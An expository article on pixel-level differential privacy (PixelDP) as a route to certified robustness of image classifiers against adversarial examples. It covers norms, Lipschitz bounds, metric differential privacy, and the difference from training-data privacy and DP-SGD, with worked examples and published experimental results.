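# Differential privacy over the features of a single input, and its relation to Lipschitz robustness

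## Background: scores, small perturbations and differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing facts about a group of people while revealing very little about any one of them. A program meets the standard by adding enough random noise that each possible result is almost as likely with a given person's record in the data as without it. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced PixelDP, or pixel-level differential privacy, which applies the standard to image classifiers to make them harder to fool. The noise masks small changes to the pixels of one image, and a classifier whose output barely responds to such changes will keep its label when somebody tampers with the picture. Differential privacy is closely related to the Lipschitz condition, an older mathematical way of describing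 functions that respond only a little to small changes.

### From scores to a label

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For images the input x is a long vector of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour), often on a scale from 0 to 1. Most classifiers reach the label in two steps. A scoring function turns x into one score for each of the K labels, y₁(x), …, y_K(x). The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people usually read them as probabilities. The classifier f then returns the label with the highest score, an operation with the name argmax:

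f(x) = argmax_k y_k(x)

Suppose a classifier with two labels, "stop sign" and "yield sign", gives an image scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The label is "stop sign". It would also be "stop sign" at 0.51 and 0.49, but a much smaller shift in the scores would then change it.

### Adversarial examples

Small perturbations that change a network's label are easy to find. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and used an optimization procedure to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce it. They succeeded with every network and every image they tried, and the altered images, which they named adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Lecuyer and colleagues' paper writes the altered image as x + α, where α is the perturbation. In an example from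 the slides for their talk, a small α changes the scores from (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6) to (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), which changes the label from the fourth class to the second.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial perturbations of the same size. In the 2013 experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, a small network for handwritten digits made no errors on its training images. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Random Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused 5%. Perturbations made against a slightly larger network also misled this one on 20% of the images, so an attacker may not need access to the model under attack.

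*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes neural networks' vulnerability to small perturbations mainly to their linear behaviour. A simple example makes this plausible. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. If each pixel moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, each contributes 0.0001 and the score rises by 1. If the directions are instead chosen by coin flip, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.01. The worst-case change is a hundred times larger than the typical random one, so testing a classifier with random noise reveals little about what an attacker could do.

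Models remain vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations after more than a decade of work. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concerns the classic network design for images. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) found that current vision-language models, which process pictures together with text, are still vulnerable to an attack computed from their image-processing part alone. Many defences have failed in the meantime. Lecuyer and colleagues recount how a stronger attack broke distillation, an early and popular defence, and how an attack that survives rotation and scaling ended the hope that ordinary camera movement would spoil the perturbations. Proofs of robustness are appealing because a defence that has withstood every known attack may still fail against the next one, whereas a proof, or certificate, covers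 all perturbations up to some size, including those nobody has thought of.

### Measuring a perturbation

"Up to some size" needs a ruler, and the usual rulers are the p-norms. For p of 1 or more, the p-norm of α is

‖α‖_p = (|α₁|^p + |α₂|^p + … + |α_n|^p)^(1/p)

As p grows, the largest entry dominates, and the ∞-norm is the size of that entry. The 0-norm counts the nonzero entries and, despite its name, is not strictly a norm. The table below gives all four for a perturbation of four pixels and for two changes to an image of 10,000 pixels: a sticker that changes 9 pixels by the full range of 1, and a faint haze that changes every pixel by 0.01.

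| Norm | How to compute it | (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | Sticker | Haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-norm | count the non-zero entries | 2 | 9 | 10,000 |
| 1-norm | add up the absolute values | 0.7 | 9 | 100 |
| 2-norm | square, add up, take the root | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| ∞-norm | take the largest absolute value | 0.4 | 1 | 0.01 |

The sticker is the smaller change in the 0-norm and the 1-norm, and the haze is smaller in the other two. A guarantee in one norm can therefore be very weak in another, so any claim of robustness has to name its norm. Lecuyer and colleagues' slides include attacks with 2-norms of 0.52 and 1.06 on a large network that classifies photographs.

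A classifier f is robust at the input x to attacks of p-norm up to L if f(x + α) = f(x) for every α with ‖α‖_p ≤ L. This means the label with the highest score at x must keep the highest score throughout that region. The definition concerns one input at a time, so researchers assess a model by checking it on a set of test images, much as they do for accuracy. It also doesn't cover changes whose size a norm measures poorly. For example, rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixels by a lot, and the result may lie far outside the region even though a person would see the same picture.

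### Lipschitz functions

A function of one variable is Lipschitz with constant K if, for every pair of points x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K · |x − y|

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input. The function f(x) = 3x has constant 3. The function x² has no constant on the whole line, since it gets steeper without limit, but between 0 and 1 its constant is 2. A step function that equals 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 on has no constant on any interval around the step. The points 0.4999 and 0.5001 are 0.0002 apart and their values differ by 1, a ratio of 5,000, and the ratio grows without limit for closer pairs on opposite sides of the step.

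A classifier's label is a step function of this kind, so a Lipschitz bound has to apply to the scores. Suppose each score in the stop-sign example has constant 1 with respect to the 2-norm. A perturbation of 2-norm r then leaves "stop sign" with a score of at least 0.9 − r and "yield sign" with at most 0.1 + r, so the label cannot change while r is below 0.4. If the constant were 10, the safe distance would be 0.04.

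The Lipschitz constant depends on the norm. For the weighted sum of 10,000 pixels above, it is 0.01 in the 1-norm, 1 in the 2-norm and 100 in the ∞-norm. Lecuyer and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of ordinary networks to the unbounded sensitivity of their scores to small input changes. Networks built from standard layers do have finite constants, but these are usually far too large to give a useful guarantee. Differential privacy, which was developed for a different problem, offers another way to obtain a bound.

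### Differential privacy

That problem is how to publish statistics about confidential records. Exact answers can leak a record even when each answer looks harmless. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) gives the example of a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees, hires one more person, and updates the figure to $505,000. Anyone can then work out the new employee's salary: 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000. If the company had added noise to both figures, the difference could have come from the new salary or from the noise.

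Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, a revision of their founding paper of 2006, turned this idea into a definition. Call two databases neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomized program M, which the literature calls a mechanism, is (ε,δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

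Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come only from the program's random choices, since the databases are fixed. The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbours, including with D and D′ swapped, so it limits the change in both directions.

The parameter ε limits how much the probabilities can differ between neighbouring databases. At ε = 0 (with δ = 0), the output has the same distribution on every database, so it is perfectly private but useless. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so an outcome with probability 10% on one database has a probability between roughly 9% and 11% on its neighbour. At ε = 5, the factor is about 148 and the guarantee is weak. The parameter also limits how much an observer can learn. The thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes an attacker who starts out 50% sure that somebody is in the data and can end up at most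 75% sure. By Bayes' rule, that limit corresponds to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Papers on adversarial examples often use the same letter for an unrelated quantity, the size of a perturbation. For example, the subtitle of *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) includes "ε ≤ 4/255".

The parameter δ is an additive allowance on top of the factor. People often describe it as the probability that the guarantee fails, which Fioretto and colleagues note is close but not exactly equivalent. Suppose a program publishes each record in full with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise leaves it out. Adding one person to the database changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1/1,000, so the program satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/1,000. Yet it exposes an average of ten people's full records from a database of 10,000. Practitioners therefore choose δ well below one divided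 by the number of records.

Differential privacy limits only how much one person's participation can affect the result, which is a narrower promise than the word "privacy" may suggest. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, discuss a smoker whose insurance premium rises after a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. They argue that the study has not leaked the smoker's information, because it would have reached the same conclusion without their record.

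The simplest private mechanism, **randomized response**, handles a single yes-or-no answer and is based on a survey technique that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. A respondent facing an embarrassing question flips a coin in secret. On tails, the respondent answers truthfully. On heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, as do those for "no", so the procedure is (ln 3, 0)-differentially private. For a different ε, the respondent can report the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and its opposite otherwise.

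Each person can now plausibly deny their answer, but a researcher can still learn from the average over many answers. If 300 out of 1,000 people have the true answer yes, the expected number of "yes" replies is 400, with 225 from those 300 people and 175 from the other 700. A researcher who knows the coin rule can work back from 400 to 300. Fioretto and colleagues illustrate this with a black-and-white Mona Lisa. They flip each pixel with probability 25%, so no single pixel is reliable, but the portrait is still easy to recognize.

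Dwork and colleagues observe that a program without randomness cannot be differentially private unless it ignores its input. If its answers on two neighbouring databases differ, each answer has probability 1 on one database and 0 on the other, so the first probability exceeds e^ε times the second, however large ε is.

Any result computed from a private output, without using the database again, satisfies the same guarantee with the same ε and δ. This property is called **post-processing**. For example, a statistical office can round a noisy count or replace a negative one with zero without weakening the guarantee. To prove the property, let g be the further computation and S a set of final results. The final result lies in S exactly when the private output lies in the set of values that g maps into S, and the privacy inequality already holds for every set of private outputs. If g is randomized,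 the same argument applies to each of its random draws. A long computation therefore needs noise at only one point, provided that nothing after that point uses the original data.

Even for ordinary databases, the requirement that neighbours "differ in one record" has two common readings. Either one database has an extra record, or both have the same number of records and one is exchanged. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this choice the *unit of privacy*, a term its glossary takes from *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

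The definition of differential privacy does not specify what a database is. Dwork and colleagues describe differential privacy as a family of definitions, one for each collection of possible datasets and each way of measuring the distance between them. Lecuyer and colleagues treated a single image as the database and its pixels as the records.

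## Defining the guarantee: which inputs count as neighbours

If an image is to take the place of the database, the definition needs a rule for which two images are neighbours. Lecuyer and colleagues use distance. Two images are neighbours if they differ by a perturbation of p-norm at most L, and the designer chooses both p and L. The private program is a randomized scoring function A: a scoring function that adds fresh random noise on every call, so that its output for one image is a distribution over score vectors. It satisfies (ε,δ)-pixel-level differential privacy, or (ε,δ)-PixelDP, if

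Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x + α) ∈ S] + δ

for every input x, every perturbation α with ‖α‖_p ≤ L and every set S of score vectors.

"Every input" means every vector of the right length, including images of static that no camera would produce. Robustness, as the previous section defined it, concerns one input at a time, whereas PixelDP is a property of the whole function. Running the function on test images therefore can't establish PixelDP, which has to be proved from the way noise is added to the computation.

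As with databases, the inequality also holds with the two images swapped, because x + α is itself an input and −α has the same norm as α.

An example shows why the definition covers every set of outputs. Suppose A returns the scores (1, 0), meaning "stop sign", on 90% of its calls for some image, and (0, 1), meaning "yield sign", on the other 10%. Its expected scores, averaged over the noise, are 0.9 and 0.1. Let ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. If S contains only (1, 0), then by the inequality A must return "stop sign" for any neighbouring image on at least 0.9/e^0.1, or 81%, of calls. The swapped inequality gives a stronger guarantee if S contains only (0, 1). It limits "yield sign" to at most 0.1 × e^0.1, or 11.1%, of calls, which leaves at least 88.9% for "stop sign".

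The trained weights stay fixed, and the training data do not appear in the inequality. A network can therefore satisfy the definition whether its training went well or badly. Even a function that ignores the image satisfies it, so PixelDP alone is not evidence of accuracy. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that their definition is formally the standard one, and that they renamed it only because they use it in such a different setting.

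### Choosing the norm

The norm should match the changes an attacker is likely to make. With the 0-norm and L = 1, neighbours differ in one entry, by any amount. This is the usual definition for databases, where one record can change completely. A pixel in a colour image has three entries, so protecting against an attacker who controls one whole pixel requires L = 3. Lecuyer and colleagues give a sticker in a self-driving car's view as an example of a threat with a small 0-norm. The 2-norm and the ∞-norm describe changes that are slight at each pixel but may affect all of them, such as a change in lighting. Researchers generally consider these attacks more powerful because people may not notice them.

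The definition of neighbours determines whether the guarantee covers the nine-pixel sticker or the faint haze from the previous section. If neighbours are images within a 2-norm distance of 1, the hazy image is a neighbour of the original, but the image with the sticker is not, since the sticker's change to the image has a 2-norm of 3. If neighbours are images that differ in at most 9 pixels, the image with the sticker is a neighbour and the hazy image is not.

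A guarantee in one norm implies a guarantee in another, though sometimes a much weaker one. When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, any change to k entries has a 1-norm of at most k, so a guarantee for a 1-norm of 9 covers the sticker and every other change to nine entries. The ∞-norm is harder to cover because if all n entries move by r, the 2-norm of the change is r√n. For handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, √n is 28, so covering every change with an ∞-norm of 0.1 takes a 2-norm guarantee of 2.8. According to Lecuyer and colleagues, this is an order of magnitude more than their method could achieve.

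Text needs a different rule because words cannot change by small numerical amounts. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) treats a sentence as the database and each word as a record. Every word has a list of synonyms, and an attacker may replace up to L words with others from their lists. Like the 0-norm, this rule counts changed entries, but it also restricts what may replace them. In a film review, for example, "fine" could be a permitted replacement for "good", but "terrible" would not be, and a classifier should respond if "terrible" replaces "good". The method also cannot add numerical noise to words, so it randomly draws substitute sentences and averages the classifier's scores over them.

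### Where the definition comes from

Distances had entered differential privacy well before 2018. Kleinberg and Ligett (2010), in *Privacy-Compatibility For General Utility Metrics*, replaced the yes-or-no neighbour relation with a metric ρ, a distance function that obeys the triangle inequality. Their definition requires, for all inputs x and z and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·ρ(x,z)) · Pr[M(z) ∈ S]

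Researchers now call this **metric differential privacy**. The permitted difference between the outputs grows with the distance between the inputs. Ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which the distance between two databases is the number of single-record changes needed to turn one into the other.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed the same kind of condition in *Fairness Through Awareness* to prevent discrimination. They wanted classifiers of people, such as one that decides which credit card a website advertises to a visitor, to treat similar people similarly. Their classifier assigns each person a distribution over outcomes, and the distributions for two people may differ by no more than the distance between those people. When the difference between distributions is measured by the largest log-ratio of probabilities, this condition is Kleinberg and Ligett's inequality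 with ε absorbed into the distance. The work is closely related to PixelDP because the input describes a single individual to be classified.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues considered justifying the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and expected that a regulator or a civil rights organization would often supply the distance. Image classifiers pose a similar problem, because a p-norm only roughly matches what people would regard as the same picture.

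*Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics* (Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues, 2013) works out what different distances mean for privacy. In one example, a social network publishes the earliest registration date among some of its users, whose dates span about 5,000 days. Under the ordinary definition, the noise has to hide a change of 5,000 days in one user's date. At ε = 0.1, the usual Laplace noise would then have an average size of 50,000 days, or about 137 years. If hiding each date to within five days is enough, the average size falls to 50 days. Larger differences between dates then get proportionally weaker protection.

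The example of smart electricity meters is even closer to images. Earlier experiments had shown that a meter's frequent readings can reveal which film a household is watching. The electricity company already knows every reading approximately, so Chatzikokolakis and colleagues wanted to hide small changes to all the readings at once. They chose the maximum distance, the ∞-norm of the difference between two series of readings.

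In location privacy, as in image classification, the whole input is a single data point. In *Geo-Indistinguishability*, Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012) consider a person in Paris who wants to find nearby restaurants without revealing an exact position, so the phone sends a randomly shifted location. Standard differential privacy, applied to a database containing only this person's location, would make every place on Earth a neighbour of every other, and the reported location would be useless. Andrés and colleagues therefore require a privacy level of ε·r within every radius r. The restaurant service learns little about where the person is within a kilometre, but the guarantee weakens with distance, so the service can tell Paris from London.

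*The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the same reason for using distances when each user submits only one record. That reason also applies to classifiers, because if all images were neighbours, a small ε would force a classifier to give a stop sign and a yield sign nearly the same scores.

Once the guarantee depends on distance, ε has a unit. Andrés and colleagues note that an ε of 0.1 per metre is an ε of 100 per kilometre. For images, the scale of the pixel values sets the unit, so a 2-norm of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a 2-norm of 25.5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

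Metric differential privacy has since become its own field. *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) surveys its uses in location services, text analysis and image processing. In *A Graph-Based Framework for Extending Metric Differential Privacy Mechanisms*, Liu and Qiu (2026) consider the benefits of metric differential privacy less evident in domains without a meaningful distance.

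### Perturbations larger than L

PixelDP sets its limit for perturbations up to L, but it implies a weaker limit for larger ones. Suppose α has a norm of 2L. The image halfway, x + α/2, is then a neighbour of both x and x + α. With δ = 0, using the inequality twice gives

Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x + α/2) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[A(x + α) ∈ S]

Doubling the perturbation thus doubles ε, and making it k times as large multiplies ε by k. This property is called **group privacy** because, for databases, it limits what the output can reveal about a group of k people instead of one. The argument works for every p-norm with p ≥ 1. It also works for the 0-norm, using an intermediate image in which half of the altered pixels have changed.

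The allowance δ grows faster than ε. The first step adds δ and the second adds e^ε·δ, so the guarantee for 2L has parameters 2ε and (1 + e^ε)·δ. For example, if one step has ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, two steps give ε = 1 and δ of about 0.13.

Someone who knows how the function adds its noise can often do better than this general argument. Lecuyer and colleagues use two standard kinds of noise, with these standard deviations:

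- Laplace noise: σ = √2 · Δ · L/ε, with δ = 0
- Gaussian noise: σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ · L/ε, for ε up to 1

Here Δ is the sensitivity, the most that the quantity receiving the noise can change per unit of change in the image. If the noise is added directly to the pixels, Δ is 1 for Laplace noise with the 1-norm and for Gaussian noise with the 2-norm. In both formulas, doubling L with σ fixed doubles ε. For example, Laplace noise with a σ of 0.14 gives an ε of about 1 for perturbations of 1-norm 0.1 and about 2 for perturbations of 1-norm 0.2.

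With Gaussian noise, δ can stay the same when the distance doubles. A σ of about 0.254 gives ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 at a 2-norm of 0.05, and ε = 1 with the same δ at 0.1. The two-step argument gave a δ of 0.13 for the same doubling. The formula doesn't cover another doubling, to a 2-norm of 0.2, because ε would be 2 and the formula holds only for ε up to 1.

### Perturbations smaller than L

Metric differential privacy becomes stricter as two inputs get closer, whereas PixelDP at a fixed radius allows the same ε for all neighbours, however close. The table compares the largest log-ratio of probabilities that each permits, with δ = 0. The PixelDP guarantee has ε = 0.5 for distances up to 1, and the two-step argument extends it to larger distances.

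| Distance between inputs | Fixed radius of 1, ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.5 per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first row matters most for robustness. For example, a program could return (1, 0) with probability 0.9 and (0, 1) with probability 0.1 when an image's average brightness is above 0.5, and swap these probabilities otherwise. No probability changes by more than a factor of 9 between any two images, so the program satisfies PixelDP with ε = ln 9, or about 2.2, for every norm and radius. But if the brightness is just above 0.5, a slight darkening can change the expected scores from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), which changes the label with the highest expected score.

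This program does not satisfy metric differential privacy for any ε, because the factor of 9 remains no matter how close the two images are. A fixed-radius guarantee can therefore hold even when the scores jump suddenly. It protects the label only if ε is small enough, relative to the gap between the expected scores, to rule out a jump that changes their order.

The noise usually provides more than a fixed-radius guarantee. The Laplace formula holds for every radius L at once, so a network with Laplace noise of standard deviation σ satisfies metric differential privacy with an ε of √2·Δ/σ per unit of distance. With Gaussian noise and a fixed δ, ε also shrinks in proportion to the distance, but δ does not. Kleinberg and Ligett remark that guarantees with a δ do not fit their framework, and Chatzikokolakis and colleagues left such a version for future work.

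Requiring the stricter guarantee at short distances does not always reduce accuracy much. *Not All Attributes are Created Equal* (2018) compares two limits on privacy loss. One is ε within a threshold distance, with no limit beyond it, and the other scales with distance. Over 1,000 random linear queries on a database, the average error was roughly the same under both. Linear queries are much simpler than neural networks, so this result may not carry over to image classifiers.

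### Robustness as the same statement

Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, went further and argued that privacy and robustness can be formally the same condition. They measure the difference between two output distributions P and Q with the Rényi divergence of order λ, where λ is greater than 1. For a finite list of outputs it is

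D_λ(P, Q) = 1/(λ − 1) · ln Σ_y Q(y) · (P(y)/Q(y))^λ

A higher order gives more weight to the outputs whose probabilities differ most. For the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the divergence of order 2 is about 2.09. As the order λ goes to infinity, the divergence approaches the largest log-ratio of the probabilities, here ln 9 or about 2.20, which ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0 bounds.

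A randomized predictor is Rényi private at radius L if the divergence between its output distributions is at most ε for every pair of inputs within L of each other. Pinot and colleagues also use the name "metric differential privacy" for a fixed-radius condition like this one, unlike most of the work above. They define robustness for an input x drawn at random from the data distribution. The predictor is robust with tolerance γ if the probability is at most γ that some input within L of x has an output distribution that differs from the one at x by more than ε.

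With γ = 0, the two definitions are almost identical. Pinot and colleagues state that a predictor is robust in this sense if and only if it is "almost surely" Rényi private, and the proof follows directly from the definitions. The result is limited because they define robustness as stability of the output distribution, and a stable distribution doesn't guarantee a stable label. The brightness program meets their definition with ε = ln 9 and γ = 0, even though a tiny change can reverse its expected scores. The equivalence does let researchers reuse methods, because noise designed for privacy also yields this kind of robustness with the same parameters.

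"Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the draw of x. Privacy has to hold around every possible input, while robustness with γ = 0 may fail around inputs that the data distribution has no chance of producing. Suppose a predictor's outputs are stable around every photograph that could occur, but change sharply on images of pure static that are farther than L from any such photograph. The predictor is robust with γ = 0 but not private. Privacy therefore implies robustness, but when γ = 0 the converse holds only around inputs that can occur. A tolerance γ above zero also permits failures around a share γ of those inputs.

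## Telling it apart from privacy for training data

When researchers call a neural network "differentially private", they usually mean that it protects the people whose records it was trained on. PixelDP applies the same inequality to the features of a single input, and a network can have either property without the other. The table compares PixelDP with two ways of protecting training data. Private training protects the records even if the developer publishes the trained weights. Private prediction keeps the weights secret and adds noise to the answers.

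| | Private training | Private prediction | Pixel-level privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | two training sets that differ in one record | two training sets that differ in one record | two versions of one test image, at most L apart |
| Where noise enters | every training step | every released answer | every prediction, in the pixels or an early layer |
| What an observer sees | the weights, and so any answer they produce | the answers only | the scores for one image |
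| Promise | one record barely changes the distribution of the weights | one record barely changes the distribution of the answers | a small change to the image barely changes the distribution of the scores |

A simple form of private prediction splits the training set into 100 parts, trains one model on each part and takes a vote among the models on every query. An extra training record affects only one model, so it can move at most one vote from one label to another. The operator adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each label's vote count and releases only the label with the highest noisy count. That answer is (ε,0)-differentially private for the training records. Under basic composition, the ε values of successive answers add up, so 1,000 answers at ε = 0.01 each give a total ε of 10. With private training, the total does not grow with the number of answers, because anything computed from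 the trained weights is post-processing and keeps their privacy guarantee.

Private prediction and PixelDP are easy to confuse because both add noise when a query arrives. The guarantee in private prediction compares outputs for the same query under two training sets, whereas the one in PixelDP compares one trained model's outputs on two versions of the query.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, describes a related misunderstanding about what private training protects. Private training limits what an attacker can learn about the training records, but it does not automatically protect the data a new user submits, and it does not stop a competitor from copying the model's behaviour by querying it.

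### Neither guarantee implies the other

A model can be perfectly private for its training data and still fail to satisfy PixelDP. Suppose a developer writes a rule by hand that returns the scores (1, 0), for "stop sign", if the first pixel is above 0.5, and (0, 1), for "yield sign", otherwise. The rule does not depend on the training data, so it is differentially private for them with ε = 0 and δ = 0. But if the first pixel changes from 0.5001 to 0.4999, the probability of "stop sign" falls from 1 to 0. The PixelDP inequality then requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which fails for every ε unless δ is 1.

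An example of the converse is a program that stores two training images, labeled "yield sign" and "stop sign", at a 2-norm distance of 4. The program adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every pixel of a query and returns the label of the stored image nearest to the result. By the Gaussian formula in the previous section, the program satisfies PixelDP with ε of about 0.51 and δ = 0.05 for perturbations of 2-norm up to 0.1. The search for the nearest image is post-processing because it uses only the noisy query and the fixed stored images.

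Suppose an attacker submits the stored yield sign as the query. The program outputs "yield sign" unless the noise moves the query more than halfway to the other image. That would take a shift of four standard deviations, so the probability of "yield sign" is 99.997%. If the training set labeled the same image "stop sign", the program could never output "yield sign". These two training sets differ in one record, so privacy for the training data would require 0.99997 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. A δ that close to 1 offers no protection. The program could display the stored image next to its label without weakening the PixelDP guarantee.

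Lecuyer and colleagues note that private learning algorithms do not necessarily produce models that satisfy PixelDP, and that their own algorithm for training PixelDP models does not make the training data private.

### How private training works

The standard method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Ordinary training measures the network's error on an example with a number called the loss. The gradient of the loss shows how it would respond to a small change in each weight, and training repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces it. DP-SGD limits each record's influence on these moves and hides what remains under noise. Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, set out the steps:

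1. Draw a random batch by including each training record independently with the same small probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients: if a gradient's 2-norm exceeds a bound C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise to every entry. The noise has a standard deviation of C times a chosen noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size and move the weights a small step against the result.
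6. Repeat for the planned number of steps, then calculate ε and δ for the whole run.

Clipping bounds the sensitivity. With C = 1, a record whose gradient has length 5 contributes a vector of length 1. If the noise multiplier is 3, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 3, which hides that contribution. But if all 128 records in a batch pull a weight in the same direction, their contributions can add up to 128, and the noise matters little. The network can therefore learn patterns that many records share while revealing little about any one of them.

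DP-SGD adds noise only during training, so the trained network returns the same scores every time it receives the same image. As explained in the first section, a program without randomness cannot be differentially private unless it ignores its input. The trained network therefore satisfies PixelDP, for any δ below 1, only if it gives every image the same scores. It may still be more or less robust in practice than an ordinary network, and researchers disagree about which to expect.

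### Robustness of privately trained models

Early experiments mostly suggested that training with differential privacy makes models less robust. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) compared models on five measures, including accuracy under two gradient-based attacks, distance from test images to the nearest decision boundary, and accuracy on corrupted images. It found that models trained with DP-SGD could be more vulnerable than ordinary ones to both adversarial examples and common corruptions. With a lot of gradient noise, however, privacy and robustness did not seem to conflict.

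Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, argue that this exception was probably an illusion caused by gradient masking. Many attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to find a harmful perturbation. When gradient masking occurs, that gradient is zero or numerically unstable, so the attack fails even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

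They trained two small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with various noise multipliers and clipping bounds. They then attacked each model on 1,000 test images it had classified correctly. On one of the networks, an attack that uses gradients stopped making progress when the noise multiplier was 2 or 3 and the clipping bound was 10. The same models were the easiest to fool with the boundary attack, which needs only the predicted labels. The table shows how often the boundary attack succeeded with a perturbation of 2-norm 1, and how large a perturbation the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for small successful perturbations, needed to fool the model every time.

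| Noise multiplier, clipping bound | Boundary attack success, LeNet | Boundary attack success, custom network | Size for 100% success, LeNet | Size for 100% success, custom network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 27.5% | 19.1% | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| 1.3, 1 | 38.5% | 21.6% | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 1.3, 10 | 57.2% | 86.9% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 3, 10 | 91.5% | 93.6% | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The two models with a noise multiplier of 1.3 have the same privacy guarantee. In DP-SGD the noise grows in proportion to the clipping bound, so ε depends on the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps, but not on the bound. For the custom network, however, the boundary attack succeeded on 21.6% of images with a bound of 1 and on 86.9% with a bound of 10. The learning rate was the same in both cases, so ten times as much noise reached the weights with the larger bound. Much of the damage seems to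 come from such training settings rather than from the privacy guarantee.

Boenisch and colleagues also deliberately looked for settings that would produce gradient masking. They found three models that looked more robust than the ordinary network, because the Carlini–Wagner attack needed perturbations of 1.34 to 1.82 to fool them, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network. But the boundary attack with a 2-norm of 1 fooled them on 81% to 95% of images, compared with 19% for the ordinary network. Most of the three models' gradients were zero, and the rest were extremely large. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) mistakenly quotes the 95% and 19%, which are success rates for adversarial examples, as success rates for membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a record was in the training set.

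*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) disputes that private training by itself makes models less robust. Its private models could be as robust as ordinary ones, and some were more robust. Some were Pareto optimal, meaning that any more accurate model was less robust. Clipping without noise, which gives no privacy, also produced comparable or better robustness. The paper argues theoretically that a private classifier can be the most robust one available. According to *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026), this theory concerns linear classifiers, so it may not carry over to deep networks.

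Certified accuracy allows a cleaner comparison because gradient masking cannot inflate it. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary models with DP-SGD models trained at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the test images and measured certified accuracy at a 2-norm radius of 0.25, which is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a proof that no perturbation within that radius can change the label. Private training raised certified accuracy from 31.8% to 50.0% on MNIST and lowered it from 34.9% to 29.8% on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small clothing pictures. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, both kinds of model did poorly, at 9.7% without private training and 9.8% with it. Private training therefore had no consistent effect on certified robustness in these experiments.

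The DP-SGD models were also more sensitive on some test images than on others. On the most sensitive images, the loss had a very large gradient with respect to the pixels, so a small perturbation could change it a lot. Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping causes this. Unusual training images tend to produce large gradients with respect to the network's weights, and clipping shrinks these gradients, so the network never learns those images properly.

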